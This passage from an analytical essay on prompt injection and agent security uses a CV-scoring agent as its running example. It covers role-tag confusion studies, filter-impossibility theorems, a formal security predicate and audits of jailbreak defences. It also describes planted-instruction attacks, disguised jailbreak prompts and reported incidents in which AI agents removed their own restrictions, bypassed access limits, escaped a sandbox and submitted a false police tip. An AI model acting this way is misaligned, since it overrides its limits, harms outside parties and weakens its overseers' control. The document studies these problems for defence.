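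Developers mark the parts of the sequence with special tokens, called role tags, that label each part as the developer's, the user's, a tool's or the model's own. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag a passage carried. Since the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

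Ye and colleagues then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83 per cent when there were no tags, and 85 per cent when the entire conversation was inside user tags. In the last case, it gave the reasoning only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. In a similar test, they put text that sounded like a user's request inside tool-output tags. For one model, the classifier gave this text an 88 per cent probability of being the user's and a 9 per cent probability of being the tool's.

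Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier found the least confusion to 70 per cent where it found the most. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues took attack text that imitated the style of a trusted source and rewrote it in a neutral style, keeping its argument. Its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

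So the tags have an effect, but in these models the style of the text can outweigh it, and the attacker controls the style. This finding covers only particular trained models and doesn't prove that training can't do better. In the same study, more ordinary planted commands succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist these commands because they have memorised familiar attacks. If so, a company can infer little from the low rates about how a model will handle an unfamiliar attack.

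### The confused deputy, then and now

The confused-deputy problem, which affects the CV scorer when it sends an email on an applicant's instructions, is much older than language models. Norm Hardy, who named it in 1988, described a compiler on a machine that many customers shared. The operating system let the compiler write to a protected folder because it kept statistics there, but the folder also held the billing records. A customer told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

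Programmers know two ways to fix this. The compiler can use the customer's rights to open any file the customer names, and use its own rights only for its statistics. Alternatively, the customer can pass the compiler a file that is already open, which requires having access to it. Both fixes work because the customer's file name always arrives in a particular field, which identifies it as the customer's, and nothing the customer writes there changes how the code treats it.

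David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy because it doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He lists three approaches that researchers are trying: detecting attacks, training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data, and marking the data more clearly. He writes that all three try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore expects that developers will probably never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection, and he advises them to reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for it.

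The argument is convincing that models can't guarantee the separation, but weaker on how often they fail. A human clerk reads both the manager's notes and customers' letters, and nothing in the clerk's brain enforces the boundary either, yet most clerks wouldn't pay out money because a letter told them to. However, the clerk knows where each page came from, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models track this poorly. Whether better training could make a model as dependable as a good clerk is an empirical question that the way models produce tokens doesn't settle.

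### Marking the privilege of a token

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that language models process sequences of tokens and "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges", meaning the authority that each piece of text ought to have. They briefly dismiss three proposed remedies. If developers add delimiters around outside text, attackers will include delimiters too. If developers rank the sources, attackers will claim a high rank. Adding a second model to check the first doubles the number of models that someone can attack.

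An attacker can easily copy a delimiter made of ordinary characters, but role tags are reserved tokens, which Ye and colleagues describe as controlled by the provider. Their experiments show that the style of the text still overrides genuine, correctly placed tags. This is a worse problem than forgery, because a provider can use ordinary code to stop outsiders' text from turning into role tags.

Raghavan and Schneier claim more broadly that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. A fast, smart agent doesn't verify what it reads. A smart, secure agent checks everything, slowly, because another model can't be trusted to do the checking. A fast, secure agent has deliberately limited abilities. This is a useful description of the choices, but they offer no proof of it. The CV scorer that can only store a number is fast and secure, and it may be all that the company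 needs.

They also compare prompt injection to diseases in which the immune system attacks the body because an invader resembles healthy tissue. They think a model can't filter out malicious prompts without also rejecting legitimate ones. Three groups of researchers have tried to prove roughly similar claims.

### Theorem one: filters much weaker than the model

Many companies use a small, fast classifier to block harmful prompts before they reach a large model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such filters. The proof uses the same kind of reasoning as Goldwasser and Micali's definition of semantic security in cryptography, which treats two things as indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

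The theorem applies to any generator of innocent prompts that produces enough variety. For each such generator, there exist a model and an attacker's prompt generator such that the attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, and extra processors don't help. The best-known design uses repeated squaring:

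solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes, r is a random number, t is the number of squarings, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. Take n = 55 and r = 2. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can instead divide the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, keep the remainder 24, and compute 2^24, which leaves 16 on division by 55. This shortcut takes five multiplications. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, it takes only a few thousand, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

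In the proof, the attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and ciphertext together look like random digits. The attacker feeds these digits to a text-generating program in place of its random choices, and the program writes a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The model in the theorem recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, because doing so would amount to breaking the puzzle.

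Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters on the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns harm that becomes apparent only after far more computing than the model or the filter can do. They point out that when harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Checking that the CV scorer's emails go only to applicants is easy, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter for that.

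The weak point of the main theorem is that its model was built on purpose to look for hidden puzzles. In *Lecture 18*, their student notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks, and that it doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. In the first version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argued that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. Their example was a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that was once a theoretical curiosity and cost its victims more than $60 million in 2016.

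That reply is fair as a warning, but the theorem still isn't about models that nobody has rigged. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went too far in reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem matters most to a company or regulator that can't inspect a model it received from a supplier it doesn't trust. A rigged model would behave normally on innocent prompts, so ordinary testing wouldn't expose it. The 2025 version also proves that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter as powerful as the model fails. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and this follows naturally from the theorem. Their further conclusion, that spending on safety must match or exceed spending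 on capability, doesn't follow, because the theorem gives no minimum for protecting a model that nobody has rigged.

In experiments on real filters, the researchers ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts past two small classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard let through 34 per cent and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79 per cent. When the researchers disguised the prompts in a form that the large model could decode, the rates rose to as much as 88 and 92 per cent respectively. Quanta Magazine describes related work in which disguised requests got past the protections of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These tests show how poorly small filters handle text they can't decode. A filter could reject all such text, but that wouldn't stop the prompts in the theorem, which look normal.

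### Theorem two: smooth rewriting

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it, instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) call such a defence a wrapper and prove that no continuous wrapper can both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every prompt safe. Continuous means that very similar prompts get very similar rewrites.

In the theorem, each prompt x has a harm score f(x) and is safe if that score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper D turns x into D(x). If f is continuous, safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), then no continuous D satisfies both D(x) = x for every safe x and f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

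A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and a prompt is strictly safe if its score is below 0.5. The wrapper must leave every strictly safe prompt unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so it lets through one prompt that isn't strictly safe.

This failure can be limited to a single point. Suppose the wrapper reflects every number above 0.5 to the other side of it, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.4. This wrapper is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt above the threshold safe. Only 0.5 stays at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's result is harmless if behaviour at the threshold is harmless. To get a larger failure, they add the condition that the score rises past the threshold more steeply than the wrapper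 can compensate for. A whole region of prompts then stays unsafe after rewriting.

The assumption of continuity is doubtful for text. Changing "do" to "do not" is a small edit with a large effect, and a wrapper can treat the two sentences quite differently. On its project website, *The Defense Trilemma* argues that defences such as embedding-based rewriting are effectively continuous, and that any finite set of observed scores fits some continuous score function. The second point is correct, but it covers only the score. The wrapper must be continuous too, and a rule that replaces every prompt above a cutoff with a stock sentence is not. In the example above, sending everything from 0.5 upwards to 0 leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes the rest safe. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample themselves.

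The theorem also has a version for finite sets, which does not require continuity. In that version, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since the wrapper is meant to make attacks harmless. However, anyone who wants a record of an attack has to log it before the wrapper rewrites it.

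The experiments are consistent with the theorem. On a map of 82 groups of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 were unsafe. The theorem predicted that a smooth wrapper would leave at least three particular groups unsafe, and the wrapper left those three and 65 others unsafe. Wrappers that could jump between places on the map did better as the jumps got longer, and with long enough jumps none of the 82 groups remained unsafe. GPT-5 Mini never scored above the threshold of 0.5, so the theorem didn't apply to it. The jumps were made on the map of scores, not in a working product, so they don't prove that such a wrapper would be easy to build.

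Bhatt and colleagues checked their mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a real defence. They say the theorem does not cover training the model, changing its architecture, filtering its output, asking a person, or using classifiers that reject prompts outright, which include many of the detectors that companies buy. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a post for users of a programming agent, nevertheless counts their theorem as one of two formal proofs that nobody can fully solve prompt injection in agents. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* more carefully calls it narrower than the other proof, by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, which challenges the whole idea of separating data from instructions.

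### Theorem three: shared embeddings

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) presents a theorem about the model itself. The theorem comes closest to the NCSC's argument because it starts from the fact that trusted and untrusted tokens share one set of embeddings and pass through the same layers.

They define a property called semantic-faithful control. It concerns a model's decisions about refusing, calling tools, choosing a policy and writing to memory. These decisions may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how someone has encoded it. In symbols, let s be the trusted instructions and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. Then the model must satisfy

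C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

where C gives the probabilities of the control decisions. If an applicant submits the same CV with different formatting, the chance that the scorer sends an invitation must be exactly the same. Pant and colleagues argue that no mechanism inside the shared layers can guarantee this for every input.

The proof has three parts. In the first, an ideal observer looks at the model's internal numbers and guesses whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the observer's smallest possible error rate is

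½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of numbers have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, the best observer is wrong 1 per cent of the time. In the second part, Pant and colleagues point out that untrusted text must feed into the sums behind the control decisions, because a model that ignored it would be useless. In the third, they observe that developers can train a model on only finitely many ways of writing something, out of a practically unlimited number. Good behaviour on the examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

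Pant and colleagues' proof that the distributions of instructions and user messages overlap covers only the raw embeddings, where a word has the same numbers whoever wrote it. They assume the overlap for the later layers, which tool decisions depend on and where each token's numbers also reflect its surroundings. They support this assumption by measuring a statistical distance between instructions and user messages at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The distance rises from 0.61 at the first to 0.91 at layer 8, then falls to 0.76 at the last, so the model does partly separate the two. But a moderate distance on this measure doesn't show that the distributions overlap, because two sets of points can lie close together without sharing any.

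The proof depends mostly on its third part, which would apply to any system that learns from examples, including a spam filter. That part shows that training doesn't guarantee equal treatment of u and u′. The final step of the proof is the claim that the model actually treats them differently, which doesn't follow, because a model might treat them alike even if no one can certify that it does.

Semantic-faithful control is also an odd proxy for security. A CV scorer that obeyed every planted instruction, however the applicant phrased it, would plainly be insecure, yet it would satisfy the definition because its decisions would depend only on meaning. A scorer whose chance of sending an invitation rose from 2 to 3 per cent when someone changed the font codes would violate the definition, even if no applicant could exploit the change. Pant and colleagues regard the property as the minimum for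 a secure agent, but the second scorer may well be secure enough without it.

Pant and colleagues tried five prompt injections on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The replies did change in length and wording, and they interpret this as evidence that untrusted text reaches the parts of the model that make control decisions. They concede that this doesn't strictly violate the property they define, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

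The comparison that Pant and colleagues draw with ordinary computers still holds, though they say it is not part of their proof. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to write data that the processor would run as a program. Researchers had flagged the danger by 1972, but containing it took about three decades of partial measures, including, from 2003, a hardware feature that marks regions of memory as not executable. The theorem would not apply to a model with a similar marker for tokens, to one that processed trusted and untrusted text separately, or to a system in which a conventional program outside the model decided which tool calls to allow. Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE, a research design that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings, as an early example. Such systems could still be insecure. A model could receive a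 perfectly reliable label on every token and still fail to act on it, much as the models that Ye and colleagues tested often gave more weight to the style of the text than to its tags.

### Failure rates that the theorems leave open

The three theorems rule out certain guarantees of perfection, but none gives a failure rate for a system in use. A defence that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails half the time are both imperfect in this sense, though the difference matters greatly to a company.

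The risk from this failure depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose each planted instruction independently has a 2 per cent chance of working. An attacker who sends 100 emails to an agent that reads a company's inbox then has an 87 per cent chance that at least one will work. If the defence improves until one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the same 100 emails have a 1 per cent chance, which may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters but not for one that pays invoices. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers change what fails and repeat what works, so these figures probably understate the attacker's chances.

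Limits outside the model don't depend on any of these rates. Even if the rigged model in the theorem by Ball and colleagues decrypted a hidden request to send the applicants' addresses to a stranger, it could not carry out the request from an email account that can write only to applicants.

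## When an action counts as a security violation

A CV scorer whose email account can write only to applicants can still send an interview invitation to an applicant who planted a request for one. The company gave the scorer the account to send invitations, and the email does not show whether a strong CV or a hidden instruction led to it. Many other actions are ambiguous in the same way. An agent may delete a file with the same command and the same result whether it is clearing out old drafts for the file's owner or destroying a record because of an instruction in a stranger's document.

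In *Position*, a July 2026 conference paper by Siu, He and colleagues, one author checked how widespread the problem is by going through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two sets of prompt-injection tests. For every task, the author found an ordinary situation in which a user might want the same action. One AgentDojo attack moves $30,000 out of a bank account in transfers of under $10,000 each, which a customer might also do to pay a deposit on a house without exceeding a daily limit. One WASP attack makes an outsider an owner of a software project, which a team also does when it brings in a new technical lead.

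It is easy to find one innocent explanation for each task, and doing so doesn't show how common the innocent cases are. A user who has hired a visa agency may well want to send it passport and bank details, but a bank would still be right to check such a message. The content of an action is therefore useful evidence, and Siu and colleagues slightly overstate their case in calling it "the wrong unit" of analysis. They are right that content alone can't settle whether an action is a violation.

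### The execution context and the five oracles

In a more formal paper from March, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat security as a relation between an action and its circumstances. They call this contextual security. An action is secure or insecure only relative to who asked for it, for what purpose and with what permissions. The circumstances just before an action make up the execution context:

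C = (p, Tr, M, E, S_auth, G)

For the CV scorer, p is the recruiter's request. Tr, the trajectory, lists everything the scorer has done so far on this request and what came back each time. M is its memory, which in this framework includes the developer's standing instructions, and E is the state of outside systems such as the applicant database. S_auth is the set of sources whose identity the system has verified, which includes the recruiter but not the applicant. G is a graph of permissions containing a set R of pairs (s, s′), where s may access or influence s′. R pairs the recruiter with the applicants' records, but doesn't pair one applicant with another applicant's records.

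The context doesn't directly reveal which piece of text the model acted on, or what the recruiter wanted. Siu and colleagues therefore define five functions that would supply this information, and call them oracles. A fuzzer's oracle is a practical test of failure, whereas these return the right answer by definition:

| Oracle | What it returns | Example from the CV scorer |
|---|---|---|
| H_p | The objective o₀ behind the user's request | Score this CV for the accounting job |
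| H_Tr | 1 if the steps so far serve o₀, otherwise 0 | 1 after the scorer has read the CV and the job description |
| H_a | 1 if the next action serves o₀, otherwise 0 | 0 for opening the payroll |
| I | The inputs that acted as instructions for the action | The recruiter's request, or a planted passage |
| L | The sources of an input | The recruiter, the developer or the applicant |

No real system has any of the five. Siu and colleagues call I an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Existing defences only approximate the others, for example by asking a second model whether an action fits the request. The definitions are still useful because they specify the information a defence would need.

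### The predicate, clause by clause

An action a is secure in context C if and only if all four of these conditions hold:

Task alignment: o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Tr, o₀) = 1

Action alignment: H_a(a, Tr, o₀) = 1

Source authorisation: for every instruction x behind the action and every source s of x, either s ∈ S_auth or H_a(a, Tr, o₀) = 1

Data isolation: for every source s of the data that the action sends and every destination s′, (s, s′) ∈ R

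Task alignment covers the job as a whole. It requires that the objective belong to O, the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and that the steps so far still serve that objective. A request for malware lies outside O, so a jailbreak violates task alignment before the agent has done anything. Siu and colleagues say that direct prompt injection also violates task alignment, but they measure it against the developer's objective. A recruiter who gets the scorer to ignore the rule about nationality has a verified identity but has still led the scorer away from what the developer set it up to do.

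Action alignment applies only to the next step. In one of the framework's examples, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipe ideas. If the assistant opens the user's medical records to look for dietary restrictions, it is still working on recipes, but the request doesn't justify reading the records.

Data isolation restricts where information can go. For example, it stops the scorer from quoting one applicant's salary in an email to another. The July paper describes a legal research agent that helps a lawyer on Monday with a brief involving a witness whose identity is sealed, then on Friday mentions the witness's name to a lawyer on a different case. Nothing in Friday's session looks wrong, and a benchmark that wipes the agent's memory between tasks can't detect the leak. The condition also covers the confused deputy. If a recruiter asks for the payroll and the scorer's account can open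 it, the action still violates the condition because R has no pair linking the recruiter to the payroll.

Source authorisation contains an "or" because an agent that reads outside text has to act on some of it. If a user tells the cooking assistant to follow a recipe from an unverified website, a rule against all instructions from unverified sources would stop the assistant from using the recipe's oven temperature. Source authorisation allows the assistant to set the oven because doing so serves the user's goal. It does not allow an agent to obey a line in a customer's email that says to send out the whole customer list when the user asked only for a summary.

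As printed, though, the source condition has no effect. The action condition already requires H_a = 1, which also makes the second half of the source condition's "or" true. An action therefore cannot fail the predicate merely because the wrong person asked for it.

This contradicts another of the paper's examples. The cooking assistant is ordering ingredients, and the recipe page contains a line telling it which payment card to use. Paying with that card serves the goal of ordering dinner, so task and action alignment both hold, and the paper's predicate would allow the payment. Siu and colleagues nevertheless call it a violation, reasonably, because only the user may choose the card.

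The July paper has no such exception. There, an agent violates source authorisation whenever it acts on a command from a source the deployer hasn't authorised. This rule covers the payment card, but also the oven temperature, unless asking the assistant to follow a recipe counts as authorising the recipe. A better rule would probably limit what each source is authorised for, so that a recipe could have authority over the temperature but not the card. Neither S_auth nor R can represent such limited authority.

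Siu and colleagues say they can't prove that the four properties are enough. Every attack they found documented in the 87 papers they reviewed violates at least one property. But they describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later, for some other reason, opens the folder to everyone. Each action may serve its own task, but together they expose the file.

### The CV scorer in three versions

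All four properties hold in the simplest version, where the recruiter asks the scorer to book an interview with an applicant. The scorer looks up the applicant's email address and sends an invitation. The company allows recruiters to arrange interviews, both steps serve that purpose, and the instruction came from someone whose identity the system has verified. The email gives the applicant a date and a place, which the applicant is entitled to know.

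Now suppose the recruiter asks only for a score, and the CV contains a hidden instruction to email the other applicants' phone numbers to an outsider. When the model writes the email, task alignment still holds, because the trajectory contains only the earlier steps, in which the model read the CV and the job description. Task alignment fails one step later, when the trajectory includes the email. The other three properties fail as soon as the model writes the email, because sending phone numbers doesn't help to score a CV, the instruction came from the applicant, and R doesn't allow the data to go to the outsider.

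The July paper classifies the failures differently because it measures each action against the objective the agent is currently pursuing. By that standard, the email serves the agent's new objective, and the failure is that nobody authorised that objective. Under either classification the attack breaks several rules, so a defence that enforces only one of them, such as a list of permitted email addresses, can stop it.

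In the last version, the hidden text asks only for a higher score. The model stores a 97, which is above the threshold, so the program sends an invitation. The recruiter wanted the scorer to do both.

| Property | Recruiter asks for an interview | Hidden text asks for an email to an outsider | Hidden text asks for a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Holds | Holds until the email is sent | Holds |
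| Action alignment | Holds | Fails | Depends on the score the CV deserves |
| Source authorisation | Holds | Fails | Depends on the score the CV deserves |
| Data isolation | Holds | Fails | Holds |

The request for a higher score is the hardest of the three because scoring is the task the recruiter authorised. If H_a checks only whether storing a score serves that task, every number from 0 to 100 passes. The exception for unverified sources then applies, and the predicate classifies a successful attack as secure.

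H_a could instead depend on whether storing this particular score serves the task. If a fair reading of the CV would give it 61, a score of 97 misleads the recruiter, H_a is 0, and both the action and the source conditions fail, as they should. But the oracle must then know that the CV deserves 61, which is the judgement the company built the scorer to make. Anything that could check the scores reliably could replace the scorer. A second model used as a checker would also have to read the CV, including the hidden text.

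Dropping the exception, as the July paper does, would let a company object to the planted request without judging the score, but only if someone can separate instructions from the rest of the CV. The March paper defines an instruction as an input that caused the action, and by that definition every line of a CV is an instruction. "Passed the final accounting exam in June" also raises the score, as it should, so without the exception every score would be a violation. Siu and colleagues concede that their definition treats influence as all or nothing, although it comes in degrees. The company needs to know whether a passage raised the score as evidence or as a command, and neither I nor L returns that.

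The two papers also differ on the case of an applicant who plants a request for a 97 and deserves that score anyway. With a perfect H_a, the March predicate counts no violation. Under the July rule, the system has failed if the model acted on the request, even though the score is correct. The July rule seems better here, since the next applicant to try the same thing may not deserve the score.

### Harm without an attacker

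An honest CV can also get an undeserved 97 if, for example, the model misreads a date and credits the applicant with eleven years' experience instead of one. The score doesn't serve the recruiter's goal, so H_a is 0 and the predicate classifies the score as insecure, even though nobody attacked the system.

The March paper deliberately counts some failures of this kind as security violations. In one example, a cooking assistant asked to order ingredients reads that the recipe recommends a certain pan and adds one to the cart. No outside source told it to buy the pan, and Siu and colleagues call this task drift, a failure of task alignment. Their threat model, however, describes only attackers and what they can do. Most security teams would log the misread date as a product error, and the pan is a similar case.

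Some cases depend on what the user meant. In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, Roli Bosch, the founder of LPCI Innovations, describes giving Claude Code a rule that blocked it from publishing code. When the rule got in the way, Bosch wrote that he needed to know how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". Claude Code removed the rule, published two pieces of work and offered to put the rule back. Bosch says he had wanted to review everything before it left his machine.

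Bosch calls the gap between what a user says and what an agent takes it to mean "hermeneutical security". In the predicate, the problem lies in H_p. If the message was a question, the objective was an explanation, and changing the settings violated action alignment. If it was an instruction, all four properties may well hold. The message can reasonably be read either way. Bosch also points to a more ordinary fault: the agent could edit the file containing its own restrictions, so they held only if the model followed them.

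Unintended actions can affect more than one user's settings. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models that had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on live websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, and many began with an unclear or impossible task.

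The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told, in a test, to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for tips, and on 18 July the model used it to submit a false tip. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a commentary by a law professor, notes that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

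The tip doesn't clearly count as a violation under the predicate. Filling in a form is a plausible sample task, the instruction came from Anthropic, and any member of the public may use the form. Someone could argue that a false statement about a murder is destructive, but that requires interpreting the instructions. The framework measures an action against the objective of the person who set the task, and the interests of outsiders such as the police count only if somebody has written them into O or R.

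### The argument for calling it security

It matters little to a server's owner whether a criminal or a program in a test used it without permission. The White House took this view, describing the events as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. "Unauthorised" is fair, but "fraudulent" is harder to support because Anthropic reads the record as showing that the model was writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania's law on false reports applies to "a person" who knows that the report is false.

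The protective measures are also much the same. A network block or a narrow permission works the same way whether a planted instruction or the model's own persistence led to the request. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the October report by writing, "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". Ross McKerchar of Sophos, which sells security products, had made a similar point in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* about more serious incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer. McKerchar described the OpenAI case, in which a test agent escaped its sandbox and got into another company's systems, as "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

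Disclosure is probably the strongest practical reason to count such an action as a security violation. Companies generally tell the affected parties about a breach but rarely tell outsiders about a bug. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If everyone had treated the tip as a fault in a test, the police might never have heard about it. The White House now requires AI companies to notify those affected by security incidents involving their models.

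### The argument for calling it reliability or alignment

Engineers can estimate how often accidents will happen by sampling normal use, because ordinary tasks aren't chosen to exploit the model's weak points. The PhillyVoice commentary, for example, supposes that agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, which comes to about 100 mistakes a day. That calculation is sound for accidents, but a sample of normal use would badly underestimate what an attacker could do, since attackers repeat whatever works.

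The remedies also differ. Filtering incoming text would not have helped with most of the October cases, because no hostile text was involved. The commentary traces the behaviour partly to training, which may reward a model for completing a task in a way its designers didn't intend. Anthropic says it is repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get round restrictions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists bypassing explicit denials and exceeding permissions among the alignment failures OpenAI tests for in its GPT-6.2 models. It also reports that some models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so even careful tests may misestimate how often models ignore warnings.

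In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic considers these incidents much more serious than the October cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

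Both descriptions seem right. The access, the containment and the duty to report are security matters, and a company loses something if it treats them as defects to fix in the next model. The model's readiness to get around a barrier is an alignment matter, and better containment doesn't change it. Semantic security covers only some of these events. Bosch's case belongs there because the harm came from how an ambiguous sentence was read. The false tip arguably does too, since the model treated a list of prohibitions as complete. A model that gets around a fee to reach data hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

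None of these events would appear in an attack success rate, because none involved an attack. A company that wants to know how often its agents exceed their permissions has to review the records of what they did. After the July disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training, for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about.

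## Detectors that look for malicious meaning

Anthropic's search of its transcripts could find unwanted actions only after the models had taken them. A company that runs the CV scorer would rather catch a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The usual product for this is a detector, a separate classifier or model that judges whether text or an action is malicious. The program passes each CV through the detector first. If the detector flags the CV, the program rejects the file, deletes the suspicious passage or alerts a recruiter.

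### From input to verdict

The simplest detector is a phrase blocklist, which applies signature matching to phrases from past attacks. A blocklist is fast, and staff can see why it flagged a file. But an applicant can get past it by choosing other words, and it may flag an honest security engineer whose CV describes work on prompt injection.

A perplexity filter looks for text that is statistically odd. Perplexity measures how badly a reference language model predicts a text:

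PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the reference model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and at 1 in 2,000 it would be 2,000. Some automated attacks swap tokens repeatedly until the target model complies, and the resulting text often looks like gibberish. Such text has a very high perplexity, so a filter with a suitable threshold catches it.

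Many detectors are trained classifiers. Developers train a small language model on thousands of correctly labelled harmless texts and known attacks until it scores attacks near 1 and harmless texts near 0. The company then picks a threshold, the score at which the detector flags a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest CVs.

Wrappers are defences that rewrite a prompt, for instance by paraphrasing it or changing random characters. They rely on the change breaking the attack while leaving a legitimate request usable. Many make several altered copies, run the model on each and use the majority result.

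The program can also use a second language model as a judge. It gives the judge the CV, often with the recruiter's request, and asks whether the CV contains an attack. A capable judge can understand paraphrased or foreign-language attacks that a small classifier misses. However, this requires an extra model call for every document, and the attacker can try to mislead the judge too.

### Six defences against fluent jailbreaks

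Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences of these kinds against jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language. For each defence, they stated what it assumes about an attack and predicted the results they would see if fluent jailbreaks didn't fit that assumption. They then tested five of the defences on six open models, using 100 single-message jailbreaks taken mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub.

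Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time. Four models refused all 100, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The defences barely changed the average:

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks it | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | It sits at the end of the prompt, so cutting the end exposes the harmful request | 13.2% |
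| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Blanking out words and having the model refill them removes it | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | A paraphrase destroys it but keeps a legitimate request | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | It is statistically odd | 11.5% |

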